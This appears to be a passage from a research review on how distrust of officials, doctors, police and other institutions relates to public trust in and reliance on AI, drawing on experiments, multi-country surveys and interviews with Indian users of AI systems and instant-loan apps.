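Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, studied women who might expect a man to judge them unfairly. In one of their three experiments, unemployed women chose whether a person or an algorithm would evaluate their chances of finding work, with incentives to choose honestly. They picked the algorithm more often when the human evaluator was a man than when it was a woman. The same pattern appeared in hypothetical decisions about hiring and careers. Pethig and Kroenung's explanation is that women see a larger gap in objectivity between an algorithm and a man than between an algorithm and a woman.

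That belief may not serve these women well. Pethig and Kroenung describe an algorithm from Austria's public employment service that predicted lower chances of finding work for unemployed women than for men with the same characteristics. A woman who chose such a system to avoid a man's prejudice would still get a lower score because of her sex.

In public offices, belonging to the same group as the official seems to matter in a similar way. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked 970 Americans to imagine applying for welfare and to choose a reviewer for their application from each of three pairs. The researchers randomly varied whether each reviewer was an official or an algorithm, its years of training and, for officials, their race and gender. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets them estimate how much each feature affects people's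 choices.

Respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer if it was an official rather than an algorithm, and among Black respondents the difference was about 17 points. Black respondents clearly preferred a Black official to an algorithm, but had no clear preference when the official was not Black. Gaozhao and colleagues had expected minority respondents to favour the algorithm in that case, but the results did not support this. So few people compared these particular pairs that the study could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

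Police officers may provoke a stronger reaction. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) examines automated enforcement of traffic laws. According to Gaozhao and colleagues' summary, Black citizens tended to view automation more favourably than they viewed police officers, while white citizens did not. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on the same question, describes a mock local news story about a city deciding what to do about an intersection where drivers keep running the red light.

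People may have a stronger grievance against the police than against welfare staff, which would explain why distrust of the police led them to prefer the machine, while distrust of welfare staff led only to indifference. But the machines also differ. A red-light camera does a narrow job and produces a photograph that a driver can look at and dispute, whereas an algorithm that reviews welfare applications gives the applicant much less to check.

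*Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition*, another American survey experiment on traffic cameras, tested the effect of suspicion more directly. It presented cameras to some respondents as a way to reduce racial bias in policing. This framing increased stated support (odds ratio 1.88). If half of the public supported cameras beforehand, support would rise to about 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 76%.

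Experiencing discrimination may affect people differently from reading about it. *Unveiling coping mechanisms in marketplace discrimination* reports three laboratory studies and one field study in which people relied more on AI recommendations than on human ones after another person had discriminated against them as customers. The studies support embarrassment as the explanation. After a shop assistant humiliates her, a customer may turn to AI to avoid facing another person, even if she doesn't believe its recommendations are any better.

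### When bias is possible but unlikely

Unlike the studies above, *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found no evidence that a hint of human bias makes people more likely to choose an algorithm. The experiment used real money and had 212 participants, nearly all of them students. They earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. The researchers then put them in pairs and asked whether a person or an algorithm should decide how to divide each pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

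The human decision-maker was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The algorithm drew on a survey that asked 506 people in Britain and Germany how to divide the tokens fairly. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other had earned none, 76% of respondents would have left the tokens as they were, so the algorithm did the same with 76% probability.

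To make discrimination possible, Chugunova and Luhan had everyone start by choosing which of two paintings they preferred. In some sessions they revealed these choices to both players and to the human decision-maker, who could then favour the player who had chosen the same painting. Earlier research had found that even a trivial division like this can lead people to favour their own group.

Participants chose the algorithm about equally often whether nobody knew the paintings (63.3%) or everybody did (63.9%). They also chose it about equally often whether the human might be biased against them (64.6%) or in their favor (63.4%). The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably but could have missed a small one.

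A shared taste in paintings is a weak reason to expect unfair treatment, particularly from someone with nothing to gain by it. Chugunova and Luhan acknowledge that their design tests the lower bound of the effect. Their result is therefore compatible with Bigman and colleagues' findings, but it rules out the idea that people switch to an algorithm whenever a human has the opportunity to be unfair. People seem to need some reason to think the human will be unfair before they switch.

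Most participants chose the algorithm even before anyone had grounds for suspicion, so their choice needs another explanation. One possibility is that the algorithm reflected several hundred people's views of fairness, while the human had only his own. A participant who wanted to avoid an eccentric decision could reasonably choose the algorithm, but participants who disliked risk were no more likely than others to choose it.

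Choosing the algorithm did not make participants happier with its decisions, and they were slightly more satisfied when a human had decided, even after the researchers accounted for what the decision was. They reacted worst to divisions that fitted no principle of fairness, which made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'. The algorithm produced more of these because it treated each task separately, so it could reward effort in one task and ignore it in the next.

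Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, also found that people pay close attention to the decision itself. They told 1,602 Germans that either a computer system or Germany's expert commission on vaccination had prioritised teachers or prisoners for COVID-19 vaccines. Respondents supported early vaccines for teachers (4.31 out of 5) far more than for prisoners (2.09), and saw a decision as less legitimate when it favoured a group they did not want to put first.

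Lünich and Kieslich expected trust in the decision-maker to soften this reaction, but it did not, whether the decision-maker was a computer or a commission. They measured trust rather than randomly varying it, so the causal evidence is weaker. Still, the result suggests that replacing a distrusted committee with a trusted algorithm may not persuade people to accept a decision they dislike.

### Doubts about competence

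In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether they preferred a human or an algorithm for ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. Adding a short account of the human's expertise raised the share preferring the human by 3 percentage points, while adding an account of the data behind the algorithm lowered it by 11. Giving people both accounts lowered it by 8 points, the sum of the two separate effects.

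The description may have had little effect because respondents already assumed that the human was an expert. That is likelier than the human's competence hardly mattering to them. Nobody in the study was told that the human was bad at the job, and learning that a doctor failed her exams could have a much larger effect than learning that she passed them.

The experiment by Gaozhao and colleagues gives a better idea of how much incompetence could matter. Reviewers with five or six years of training were about 30 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with less than one year, almost three times the advantage of being human. If the two effects add up, a well-trained algorithm would be chosen over a novice official by a wide margin. The researchers did not report that comparison separately, and it's unclear what respondents thought "years of training" meant for an algorithm.

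The type of work also affects how people view human involvement. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Respondents trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones in every area except investment. Investment may be an exception because people doubt that human advisers can beat the market, or because they suspect advisers of putting their own interests first. The experiment did not vary either belief, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

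### Whether people think better of the AI

Bigman and colleagues measured a choice between a doctor and an algorithm, so their results can't show whether participants had a higher opinion of the algorithm or only a lower opinion of doctors. DiGiuseppe and colleagues measured support for AI itself, but as a replacement for Powell, so respondents were still comparing the two.

In Lee and Rich's separate ratings, Americans who mistrusted the medical system trusted healthcare AI no more than they trusted doctors, and somewhat less than other participants trusted it. Their mistrust came from experience rather than from a paragraph in a survey, so they may have learned to expect unfairness from the whole medical system, including its software.

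The design of the experiments may also have kept distrust from spreading to the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues placed the doctor and the algorithm in different hospitals, so participants who distrusted the doctor could choose the algorithm without relying on the doctor's hospital. Someone dealing with a corrupt land registry can rarely use a different one. An AI that set interest rates would presumably still be run by the Federal Reserve, but respondents learned who had appointed the Fed's chair and heard nothing bad about the institution itself.

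Researchers in India showed 192 technology and law students six descriptions of AI systems for uses such as detecting skin cancer, helping judges and catching people who travel without a ticket, and varied whether a public or private body built or ran them. Students supported the systems more when the body was public. The owner clearly mattered to them, as it must if the transfer account is right. But this preference is an average across students at two elite institutions, and people with bad experiences of public offices might prefer the private version. The experiment also didn't change anything about the humans whom the systems would assist or replace.

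### No experiment on bribery

Participants in these experiments were never told that an official takes bribes, and experiments that do this seem to be missing from the literature. The closest substitute is *Till Tech Do Us Part*, a study of financial advice. It tested for betrayal aversion, an extra reluctance to take a risk when the loss would come from another person's breach of trust rather than bad luck. Betrayal aversion made participants less willing to hand decisions to a human expert, but the researchers found none towards an algorithmic expert.

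This reluctance to take advice reduced the earnings of participants offered the human expert by 20%, while those offered the algorithm had no such loss. In this setting, people accepted useful advice more readily because they did not fear betrayal by the algorithm. The same lack of fear would have hurt them if the advice had been bad or if someone had designed the algorithm to sell a particular fund.

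Bribery could affect people differently from bias or betrayal because, unlike the victims of a biased official, people facing a corrupt one can pay for the decision they want if they have the money. A contractor with money may prefer an official he can bribe to an algorithm that might reject his application on its merits, while a street trader who can't afford the bribe would prefer the algorithm. An experiment that reported only the average could find no effect because the two reactions cancelled out.

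In Chugunova and Luhan's data, participants who might have benefited from the human's favouritism chose the algorithm about as often as everyone else, so the prospect of an unfair advantage did not attract them to the human. This is only weak evidence, because the advantage they could expect was small and they had not paid for it.

News of bribery also reflects badly on the whole office, so it could make a participant want to avoid the officer and also distrust his office's AI. Evidence about biased doctors is therefore a poor guide to how people react to corruption.

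### How strong the causal evidence is

The evidence is strongest for human bias against a person's own group. Different teams have found that it moves people towards algorithms in medicine, job evaluations and traffic enforcement. The effect is usually moderate, and people often end up indifferent between the two or still prefer the human. One well-designed experiment supports an effect of partisan distrust, but it concerned an official whom few respondents will ever meet. Incompetence probably matters a good deal, but researchers have mostly described competent humans to their participants. Corruption is untested, though it is central to many claims about places with weak governance.

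Most of these results are also stated preferences rather than behaviour. Respondents who chose the algorithm's hospital didn't have to go there, and people who supported an AI central banker weren't relying on one. Three of the studies asked people to make choices with real consequences, with mixed results. Unemployed women avoided male evaluators and investors feared betrayal only by humans, but students dividing their own earnings ignored the possibility of bias.

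None of these experiments measured overreliance. The women in Pethig and Kroenung's first experiment chose an evaluator, and the patients in Bigman and colleagues' scenarios chose a hospital, but neither group then received a wrong answer from the algorithm that they could have checked. The experiments therefore cannot show whether distrust of the human made anyone less careful with the algorithm.

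## Surveys of trust in institutions and trust in AI

The experiments in the previous section gave people a reason to distrust somebody and recorded a choice made minutes later. Surveys can't do that, but they reach people who have lived with bad institutions for years, and they cover far more countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Emerging economies also tend to have weaker courts and more official corruption. This pattern fits the substitution account, but it doesn't establish that people there trust AI because they can't trust officials.

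Some of that gap may come from who answered the survey. It ran online, and the researchers matched each national sample to the population by age, gender and region. In a country where many adults are offline, an online sample will still contain too many educated city-dwellers, who may like new technology more than other adults and have an easier time with officials.

### What the 58% figure measures

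The other survey result that people often cite as evidence of substitution compares AI with politicians directly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven rounds of online discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, a newsletter article about the fourth round, instead gives 58% as the share of participants who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% who trusted elected officials to do so.

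The percentages of people who trust their chatbot and who trust officials don't show how many trust the chatbot more. Suppose that 58 of 100 participants trust their chatbot and 28 trust officials. The number who trust the chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30, if all 28 also trust their chatbot, to 58, if nobody trusts both. Some people who distrust both may distrust officials more, which would raise the number who rate the chatbot higher.

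The newsletter's version is probably right. The project asked participants to rate chatbots and other bodies separately, and its other figures for trust in chatbots are all close to 58%. The index also gives 55%, the project's research director Zarinah Agnew gives 56.6%, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% across three rounds. Somebody seems to have turned one round's share of people who trust chatbots into a comparison that the number doesn't support.

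Even the corrected figures, 58% trusting their chatbot and 28% trusting officials, don't show whether distrust of politicians makes people trust chatbots. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 20 of the 28 who trust officials also trust their chatbot, as do 38 of the 72 who don't. Trust in chatbots would then be 71% among those who trust officials and 53% among those who don't. That would be evidence for transfer, even though the headline suggests substitution. The project publishes its data, so anyone can check how the two answers are actually related.

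A more direct question produced a less dramatic result, with about 37% thinking that an AI could make better decisions for them than the politicians who represent them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* presents this as the consistent view of the global public, though only a minority holds it.

People are also much less willing to let an AI make the decision itself. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that in the project's survey, almost 40% expected an AI to weigh their interests more fairly than a person would in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% expected a person to be fairer. Only 3.7% would let an AI make the choice. Similarly, strong majorities in the six-country study by Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch preferred a human to decide.

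Each round has about 1,000 participants, so a round covering 68 countries has around 15 people per country, which limits what the results can show about any one country. Participants also chose to join an online discussion about AI, and 67% of them use AI for emotional support at least once a month, so the general public probably trusts AI less.

### Trusting the tool but not its maker

The project's participants trusted chatbots much more than the companies that make them. In Agnew's figures, 56.6% trusted chatbots and 34.6% trusted AI companies, while 15.5% distrusted chatbots and 36.9% distrusted the companies. At least 22% of participants therefore trusted chatbots without trusting the companies.

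This fits poorly with the simplest version of the transfer account, in which people judge a product by the organization responsible for it. But it doesn't refute the account, because people who distrust AI companies may still trust chatbots less than other people do, even if most of them trust chatbots more than they trust the companies.

The wording of the questions may also have widened the gap. The Collective Intelligence Project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but it asked whether AI companies do what is right. Someone might reasonably think that a company harms workers or misuses data but that its chatbot gives her good advice about her lease. She has found the advice useful, and she knows the company mostly from the news.

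A similar difference may explain how chatbots compare with human institutions. Chatbots ranked above civil servants, corporations, and faith and community leaders (whom 44.2% trusted), but below family doctors and public research institutions. People often know their family doctor personally and can sometimes change to another one, as they can with a chatbot, whereas few have met their representative. So people may trust chatbots more than politicians partly because they have chosen the chatbot and use it themselves. The ranking also shows that chatbots have not displaced human experts in general, which fits the weaker form of substitution, where AI gains most against the people who are least trusted.

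Trusting a chatbot but not the company that makes it is risky. The user is still relying on the company, which decides how the chatbot behaves and can change it.

### Weak institutions and their rivals

*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) examines a 2023 survey of 31 countries in which people in developed Western economies were less positive about AI than people in emerging and non-Western ones. One explanation Howell considers is the substitution account, which holds that where democratic institutions are weak, people may prefer the precision of an algorithm to inconsistent or corrupt officials.

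Howell tested how each country's answers varied with its education, income, democratic institutions and "Western-ness". People in richer and better-educated countries reported less understanding of AI, less willingness to trust it and less expectation that it would change their lives. The share of people who viewed AI positively was smaller in Western countries and in countries with stronger democratic institutions. The substitution account predicts the result for democratic institutions.

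These characteristics occur together, so it is hard to tell from 31 countries which of them matters. Sweden, for example, is rich, educated, Western and democratic. The finding about understanding is also suspicious, because it would be odd if people really understood AI better where they had less schooling. More likely, respondents in some countries are readier to agree with positive statements about themselves and about AI, or the online samples there contain unusually well-informed people. Either would also make trust in AI look higher.

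Howell also suggests that people in rich democracies look to regulators and other public bodies for assurance about AI, because they already rely on them to know when it is safe to deal with strangers. Regulation may itself affect how safe AI seems, whether or not the rules are necessary. On this view, people in a country with weak institutions might be more positive about AI because no regulator has drawn attention to its risks, and not necessarily because they want to escape corrupt officials.

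An older survey suggests that region matters more to opinions of AI than the quality of institutions does. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed phone interviews that the Pew Research Center conducted with 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. The share who called AI a good thing for society was highest in India (84.5%), followed by Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and lowest in France (43.4%). Singapore has one of the least corrupt governments in the world, and its people were almost as positive as India's. In Brazil and Malaysia, where corruption is a much bigger problem, the shares were 55.4% and 54.3%, close to those in Germany and the United Kingdom. If people embraced AI mainly to get away from bad officials, support should have been higher in Brazil than in Singapore.

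These interviews predate ChatGPT, and people can think AI is good for society without relying on it. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people would hand particular roles to an AI, which is closer to reliance. It used a survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries from the summer of 2023, which asked, for example, whether they would let an AI doctor diagnose them.

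The table shows the average share willing to use AI in each role. It also shows how the odds of being willing changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in online information, and how women's odds compared with men's.

| Role given to AI | Willing | Odds ratio, trust in online information | Odds ratio, women against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7% | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| Mental-health adviser | 60.6% | 1.59 | 0.70 |
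| Teacher for one's child | 49.8% | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 1.66 | 0.55 |

For the doctor, an odds ratio of 1.66 means the predicted chance of being willing rises from 30% among people with low trust in online information (one standard deviation below average) to 55% among people with high trust (one above). No other psychological factor had as large an effect; the next largest was optimism about one's own future, with odds ratios between 1.12 and 1.37. Anxiety and loneliness had little effect, even for the companion, perhaps because that question described an AI that helps with day-to-day tasks and didn't mention companionship.

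The survey had no question about courts, officials or doctors, so it can't test the substitution account directly. Still, the results don't suggest that people turn to AI out of desperation. People who were more satisfied with their lives were somewhat more willing to accept an AI doctor (by 7 percentage points between low and high satisfaction) and an AI teacher (by 8 points). If bad human services were driving people to AI, one might expect dissatisfied people to be more willing. The main result calls for some caution because the paper describes the scale for trust in online information inconsistently, labelling 5 as complete trust but adding that higher scores mean less trust. The analysis treats the association as positive, which is the more plausible direction.

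Willingness to accept an AI doctor ranged from 25.6% to 71.3% across countries. Adjusting for respondents' gender, trust in online information, mood and outlook reduced the variation between countries by only about 28%, and a gap of nearly 30 percentage points remained between the most and least willing countries. Weak institutions could account for some of that gap, but so could income, media coverage, culture or differences in how people answer surveys.

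### How country averages can mislead

According to the substitution account, someone who distrusts officials will rely on AI more than someone in the same position who trusts them. Comparing countries couldn't establish this even if trust in AI were highest in exactly the countries where trust in government is lowest, because the people who trust AI in those countries may not be the ones who distrust the government. Inferring how individuals behave from patterns among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

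The table shows two invented countries. In the first, only 20% of people trust the government, and in the second 70% do.

| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust the government | 20% | 70% |
| Trust in AI among those who trust the government | 80% | 50% |
| Trust in AI among those who don't | 60% | 30% |
| Trust in AI in the whole country | 64% | 44% |

In both countries, people who distrust the government are 20 points less likely to trust AI than those who trust it, as the transfer account predicts. But the country with less trust in government has 20 points more trust in AI, so a journalist who saw only the first and last rows of the table would report substitution.

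In Rice and Wu's data, differences between economies made up only about 7% of the variation in opinions of AI. The rest was between people in the same economy.

### People who trust institutions tend to favour AI

Rice and Wu could compare people within each economy because the survey also asked how much they trusted the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what is right. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 4. Across all 20 economies, each extra point was associated with 1.66 times the odds of calling AI good for society, after adjusting for sex, age, education, religiousness and views about science. If one person had a 50% chance of calling AI good, an otherwise similar person whose trust score was one point higher would have a 62% chance.

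The association was positive in every economy, so distrustful people did not favour AI more in any of them. It was statistically significant in 17, but not in India, South Korea and Taiwan, where most people liked AI whatever they thought of their institutions. The association was also fairly weak in Brazil and Malaysia (odds ratios of 1.40 and 1.42) and strong in France and the Netherlands (2.27 and 2.18). That might mean that substitution partly offsets transfer where institutions are worse. But the odds ratio was 1.76 in Russia and 1.32 in Spain, so the pattern is inconsistent at best.

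Trust in business leaders had the strongest link with opinions of AI, and trust in the military had none. This makes sense if people judge AI partly by those who build and sell it. Rice and Wu also cite an earlier survey of 17 countries by Gillespie and others, which found a strong association between people's general trust in institutions and their confidence in those institutions to use and govern AI. Much the same research team also found more trust in AI in emerging economies, which is consistent with this association, as the example of the invented countries shows.

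Parliaments are a harder test, because people who despise politicians have an obvious reason to want a machine in their place. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analysed answers from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, collected in November 2024. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), respondents rated their support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and for AI or robots that make decisions instead of politicians. The next table shows how much support changed with each extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale. The second figure in each cell is also adjusted for respondents' general attitudes to AI, such as whether it scares them.

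| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament | 0.10, then 0.05 | 0.08, then 0.06 |
| Deciding instead of politicians | 0.02, then −0.01 (neither significant) | 0.05, then 0.03 |

These effects are modest. Support for AI as an assistant would differ by 0.6 points on the five-point scale between the least and most trusting Britons. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let it use AI, and in Japan they were also more willing to let AI take over politicians' decisions. The last result is hard to explain by people substituting AI for institutions they distrust, since people who trust politicians have less need to replace them.

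In the UK, trust in government made no difference to support for replacing politicians with AI. Nearly four in five respondents rejected the idea outright, so distrust could hardly have lowered support further, but it could have raised it and didn't. Perhaps some distrustful Britons wanted AI to replace politicians while others assumed that the same politicians would control it, and the two groups cancelled each other out.

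Pickering and colleagues also asked how much respondents trusted other people in general. The figures in the table are adjusted for their answers, which reduces the bias from people who give everything high ratings, so a trusting temperament is unlikely to explain all of the association.

Their results on ideology point more towards substitution. Right-leaning Britons were more supportive of both uses of AI, while ideology made no significant difference in Japan. Pickering and colleagues suggest that British conservatives associate AI with economic growth and national competitiveness. Another possibility is that people on the right in Britain had more reason to want someone or something other than the government to decide, because Labour was in power at the time, whereas Japan's government was conservative. This pattern would resemble the one in DiGiuseppe and colleagues' experiment on the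 Federal Reserve, but two countries at a single moment are weak evidence for it.

Trust in an AI system also depends on who owns it. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, people are more optimistic about government use of AI when they are confident that public bodies handle data well and regulate new technologies appropriately. This is the narrow form of trust transfer, in which people judge a government's AI by how they expect the government to behave.

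The survey of Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT shows the same pattern for products that people choose for themselves. Huang and colleagues found that the link between institutional trust and trust in the two systems held after they controlled for age, gender and whether respondents were students. But they accepted only people who had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign product, which excluded anyone who distrusted the state enough to avoid Chinese AI altogether. Those people would show most clearly whether distrust leads users to a foreign alternative.

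In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence*, König (2023) surveyed 1,115 Germans and found that populists appear to oppose AI in political decisions, although they might seem the group most likely to want politicians replaced. König reasons that populists want politicians to carry out the will of the people directly, and that a remote system that calculates the best policy is no better at this than a remote elite. People who saw democracy as giving citizens whatever they currently want were more accepting of AI, while committed liberal democrats were less accepting.

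This is weaker evidence against substitution than it seems, because König deliberately defined populism as a view of how democracy should work and measured discontent with politicians separately. A German who thinks every politician is corrupt but does not want direct rule by the people would not count as a populist in this analysis.

König also warns about surveys that seem to show the opposite. IE University, a Spanish institution, reported in 2021 that roughly half of Europeans would replace members of parliament with AI. Support ranged from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. But the question was whether respondents favoured cutting the number of parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI. Some people probably agreed because they wanted fewer politicians, and the answers don't show how many would have supported giving AI a role in parliament without that cut.

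### Deferred trust among Colombian students

One study reports that people who trust humans less choose AI more. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations and asked whom they would consult in each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend or other peer, an adult, or a priest. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone.

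Students chose an adult 35% of the time, the AI 28% and a peer 25%. In one group of nine mostly factual situations, the AI received 74% of the choices. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained statistical models to predict who would choose the AI in three situations where it was popular, using each student's background and earlier ratings of trust. Students with lower trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the AI. The researchers call this deferred trust, meaning that distrust of humans leads people to rely instead on an AI that seems more neutral or competent.

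The models were poor at predicting, however. One measure is how often a model ranks a randomly picked student who chose the AI above one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three models scored 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63, with large variation between test runs. The paper emphasises average precision, on which the models scored 0.86 to 0.88, but that measure is high whenever most students choose the AI. The published scores imply that about 80% did so in these three situations, so a random ranking would have scored around 0.8. Always predicting "AI" would have been right about 80% of the time, while the models were right 61–71% of the time.

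The format also favours substitution, since students who ruled out priests and adults had to pick from the remaining three advisers. The study didn't measure distrust of institutions, and a student who wouldn't ask a priest for advice may fully trust the courts and the tax office. The students most inclined towards AI tended to come from better-off families, which doesn't fit the idea that AI appeals most to people whom institutions serve badly. The study is a reasonable source of hypotheses about how people choose advisers, but it had only 55 students and didn't experimentally change their trust, so it can't outweigh national surveys with opposite results.

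### When bad institutions affect everyone

The individual surveys make it unlikely that distrust of institutions generally raises people's opinion of AI. Bad institutions could still make people rely on AI more, because they also affect people who trust them. If a land registry takes two years and a bribe to answer a question, a farmer who says he trusts the government has as much reason to ask a chatbot as a neighbour who distrusts it.

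In the invented table, trust in AI is 30 points higher in the country with weak institutions, both among people who trust the government and among those who don't. Bad services could explain the difference. Comparing trusting and distrustful people within that country would not reveal this, because both groups use the same registry. Concluding from a comparison of individuals that a country's institutions don't matter would be the same kind of mistake as inferring individual motives from country averages.

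Most of these surveys also measured opinions of AI or support for its use rather than reliance on it. A person who distrusts institutions and trusts AI slightly less than her neighbours do, but uses it more, would therefore count as evidence for transfer, even though she fits the weaker form of substitution.

Rice and Wu recommend combining individual answers with measures of each economy, such as internet and mobile phone use. Researchers could add measures of corruption and waiting times to test whether, among people with equal trust in their government, those with worse public services rely more on AI. Comparing districts within one country would be better still, because their residents share most of the same laws, media and AI products. If people in a district with a notoriously corrupt land registry asked a chatbot more of their land questions than people of similar income and schooling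 in a district with an honest one, culture would be a much less convincing explanation for the difference.

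## Interviews with people who live with failing institutions

An interviewer can ask a farmer whether he consults a chatbot about his land to avoid a corrupt clerk, to save the bus fare to town or to try something his nephew recommended. Survey answers rarely show this. But interviews with a few dozen people, often chosen because they have something to say, can't show how common each reason is. Researchers also can't tell from them whether anyone relied on AI too much unless they know that the AI was wrong.

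The interviews by Kapania and colleagues on AI authority in India come closest to the substitution account. The researchers interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459 about four imagined AI systems, one each for deciding on loans, giving financial advice, diagnosing illnesses and finding a hospital. In the survey, 79.2% of respondents accepted the AI's decisions.

### Where AI authority comes from

Kapania and colleagues trace this authority to four sources. The first is ineffectual institutions, which led people to hope that a machine would treat them better. The second is optimistic narratives about AI from its promoters. The third is earlier experience with technology, since someone whose phone finds the quickest route home may expect a loan system to be just as dependable. The fourth is a lack of alternatives.

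Only the first of these four sources involves distrust. Optimistic stories and a good navigation app would influence someone with an honest bank manager just as much. Rice and Wu found that most Indians liked AI whatever they thought of their institutions, as one would expect if optimism accounts for most of AI's appeal in India. The interviews can't show how much each source contributes, because the same person may well have encountered all four.

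*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports a similar mixture in research on facial recognition in Mozambique. People there were optimistic despite the risks they saw, partly because they believed AI could ease severe problems in local administration and infrastructure.

The systems in Kapania and colleagues' study were imaginary, but for *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 people, mostly from southern India, who had used real instant-loan apps. These apps apply machine learning to credit scores and data from the applicant's phone, and lend small sums within minutes. All the participants had lost a good deal of income during the COVID-19 pandemic.

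The participants distrusted banks mainly because banks had shut them out. Banks required a guarantor, home visits by loan officers, and documents that several participants had never had, and they might still refuse a loan after weeks of haggling. One participant recalled bank staff who blamed the server and told people to come back the next day. Moneylenders were quicker but frightening. One had lent a participant 2,000 rupees (about $27), demanded 500 rupees in interest within a month, and harassed the borrower for it. Asking relatives for money could be humiliating. When one mother asked hers for help with school fees, they told her to move her child to a free government school.

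The borrower whom the moneylender had harassed turned to an app that gave three months to repay and charged 300 rupees in interest. Someone could prefer those terms without having a high opinion of machine learning. These interviews fit the comparison central to the weaker form of the substitution account, but exclusion, harassment and shame drove people away, rather than bribery.

But the apps were not always cheaper. They often took 20–25% of the loan in fees before paying it out, then charged interest of 15–35%. On a loan of 2,000 rupees, the fees alone would come to 400–500 rupees, about what the moneylender had wanted. A borrower who compared only speed and courtesy could miss this.

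People who value an AI system because it removes the officer may not want him back as a supervisor. Several participants in Kapania and colleagues' study saw a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or can change the AI's decision, as interference. This is a problem for any rule that relies on human review to protect them. Their view is reasonable if they expect the reviewer to ask for money, but it would be a mistake if the reviewer were honest and the AI often wrong.

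The survey figure deserves less confidence than the interviews. The 79.2% includes respondents who called themselves "moderately accepting", which could describe someone who merely puts up with a decision. The respondents also came from an online panel and had all heard of AI, so the figure leaves out the many Indians who are offline or have never heard of it. And the scenarios were made up, so accepting an AI's decision had no consequences for them. The authors worked at Google, which has a commercial interest in how Indians see AI, but they warn about too much acceptance, so it isn't clear which way this interest would have biased them.

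### How users come to blame themselves

Kapania and colleagues describe four attitudes that AI authority produced. People had faith that the system was right without having seen much evidence. They forgave its mistakes and were grateful for help they had not received elsewhere. When something went wrong, they often blamed themselves. A rejected loan applicant, for example, would assume the problem was in his documents.

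Self-blame matters most for overreliance because it stops people from noticing errors. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lowered their expectations of it. But if a sound application is rejected and the applicant thinks he filled in the form badly, he takes the mistake to be his own and has no reason to lower his expectations.

He needn't be foolish to do this. Suppose that he believes the system wrongly rejects 1% of sound applications, and that he has a 10% chance of having spoiled his own application, which always leads to rejection. After a refusal, he should put the chance that the system was at fault at only about 8%:

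0.9 × 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08

If he had started by believing that the system wrongly rejects 10% of sound applications, the same refusal would lead him to think there was a 47% chance that the system was at fault. (The numbers are invented.) People who begin with great faith in a system thus learn very little from its errors and keep their faith. Low confidence in their own abilities has the same effect, since it makes them think it more likely that the mistake was theirs. A lender that gave a reason for each refusal would let applicants learn from the system's errors, because they could check whether their documents really were at fault.

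The lender loses information too. If nine out of ten wrongly rejected applicants blame themselves and say nothing, it will receive complaints about only a tenth of those rejections.

Ramesh and colleagues found this reaction among real borrowers. One woman was confident she was creditworthy, but when an app turned her down without explanation, she decided she must have made a typing mistake. Another participant decided after a bad experience that such technology was not for people like them, and gave up on it. Participants were ashamed of these episodes and less likely to tell their friends about them, so their friends had less chance to learn from them too.

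Borrowers were grateful enough to tolerate worse treatment than an unexplained refusal. Several had dealt with predatory lenders that operated through the apps. One lender sent a borrower's photograph and details to friends and relatives. The borrower lost friends and a job, and attempted suicide. Yet very few participants criticised the platforms. Participants saw the loan as a favour, and felt that accepting harsh terms and handing over their contacts, photographs and location was part of being an honest debtor. One woman compared this to pledging gold for a gold loan.

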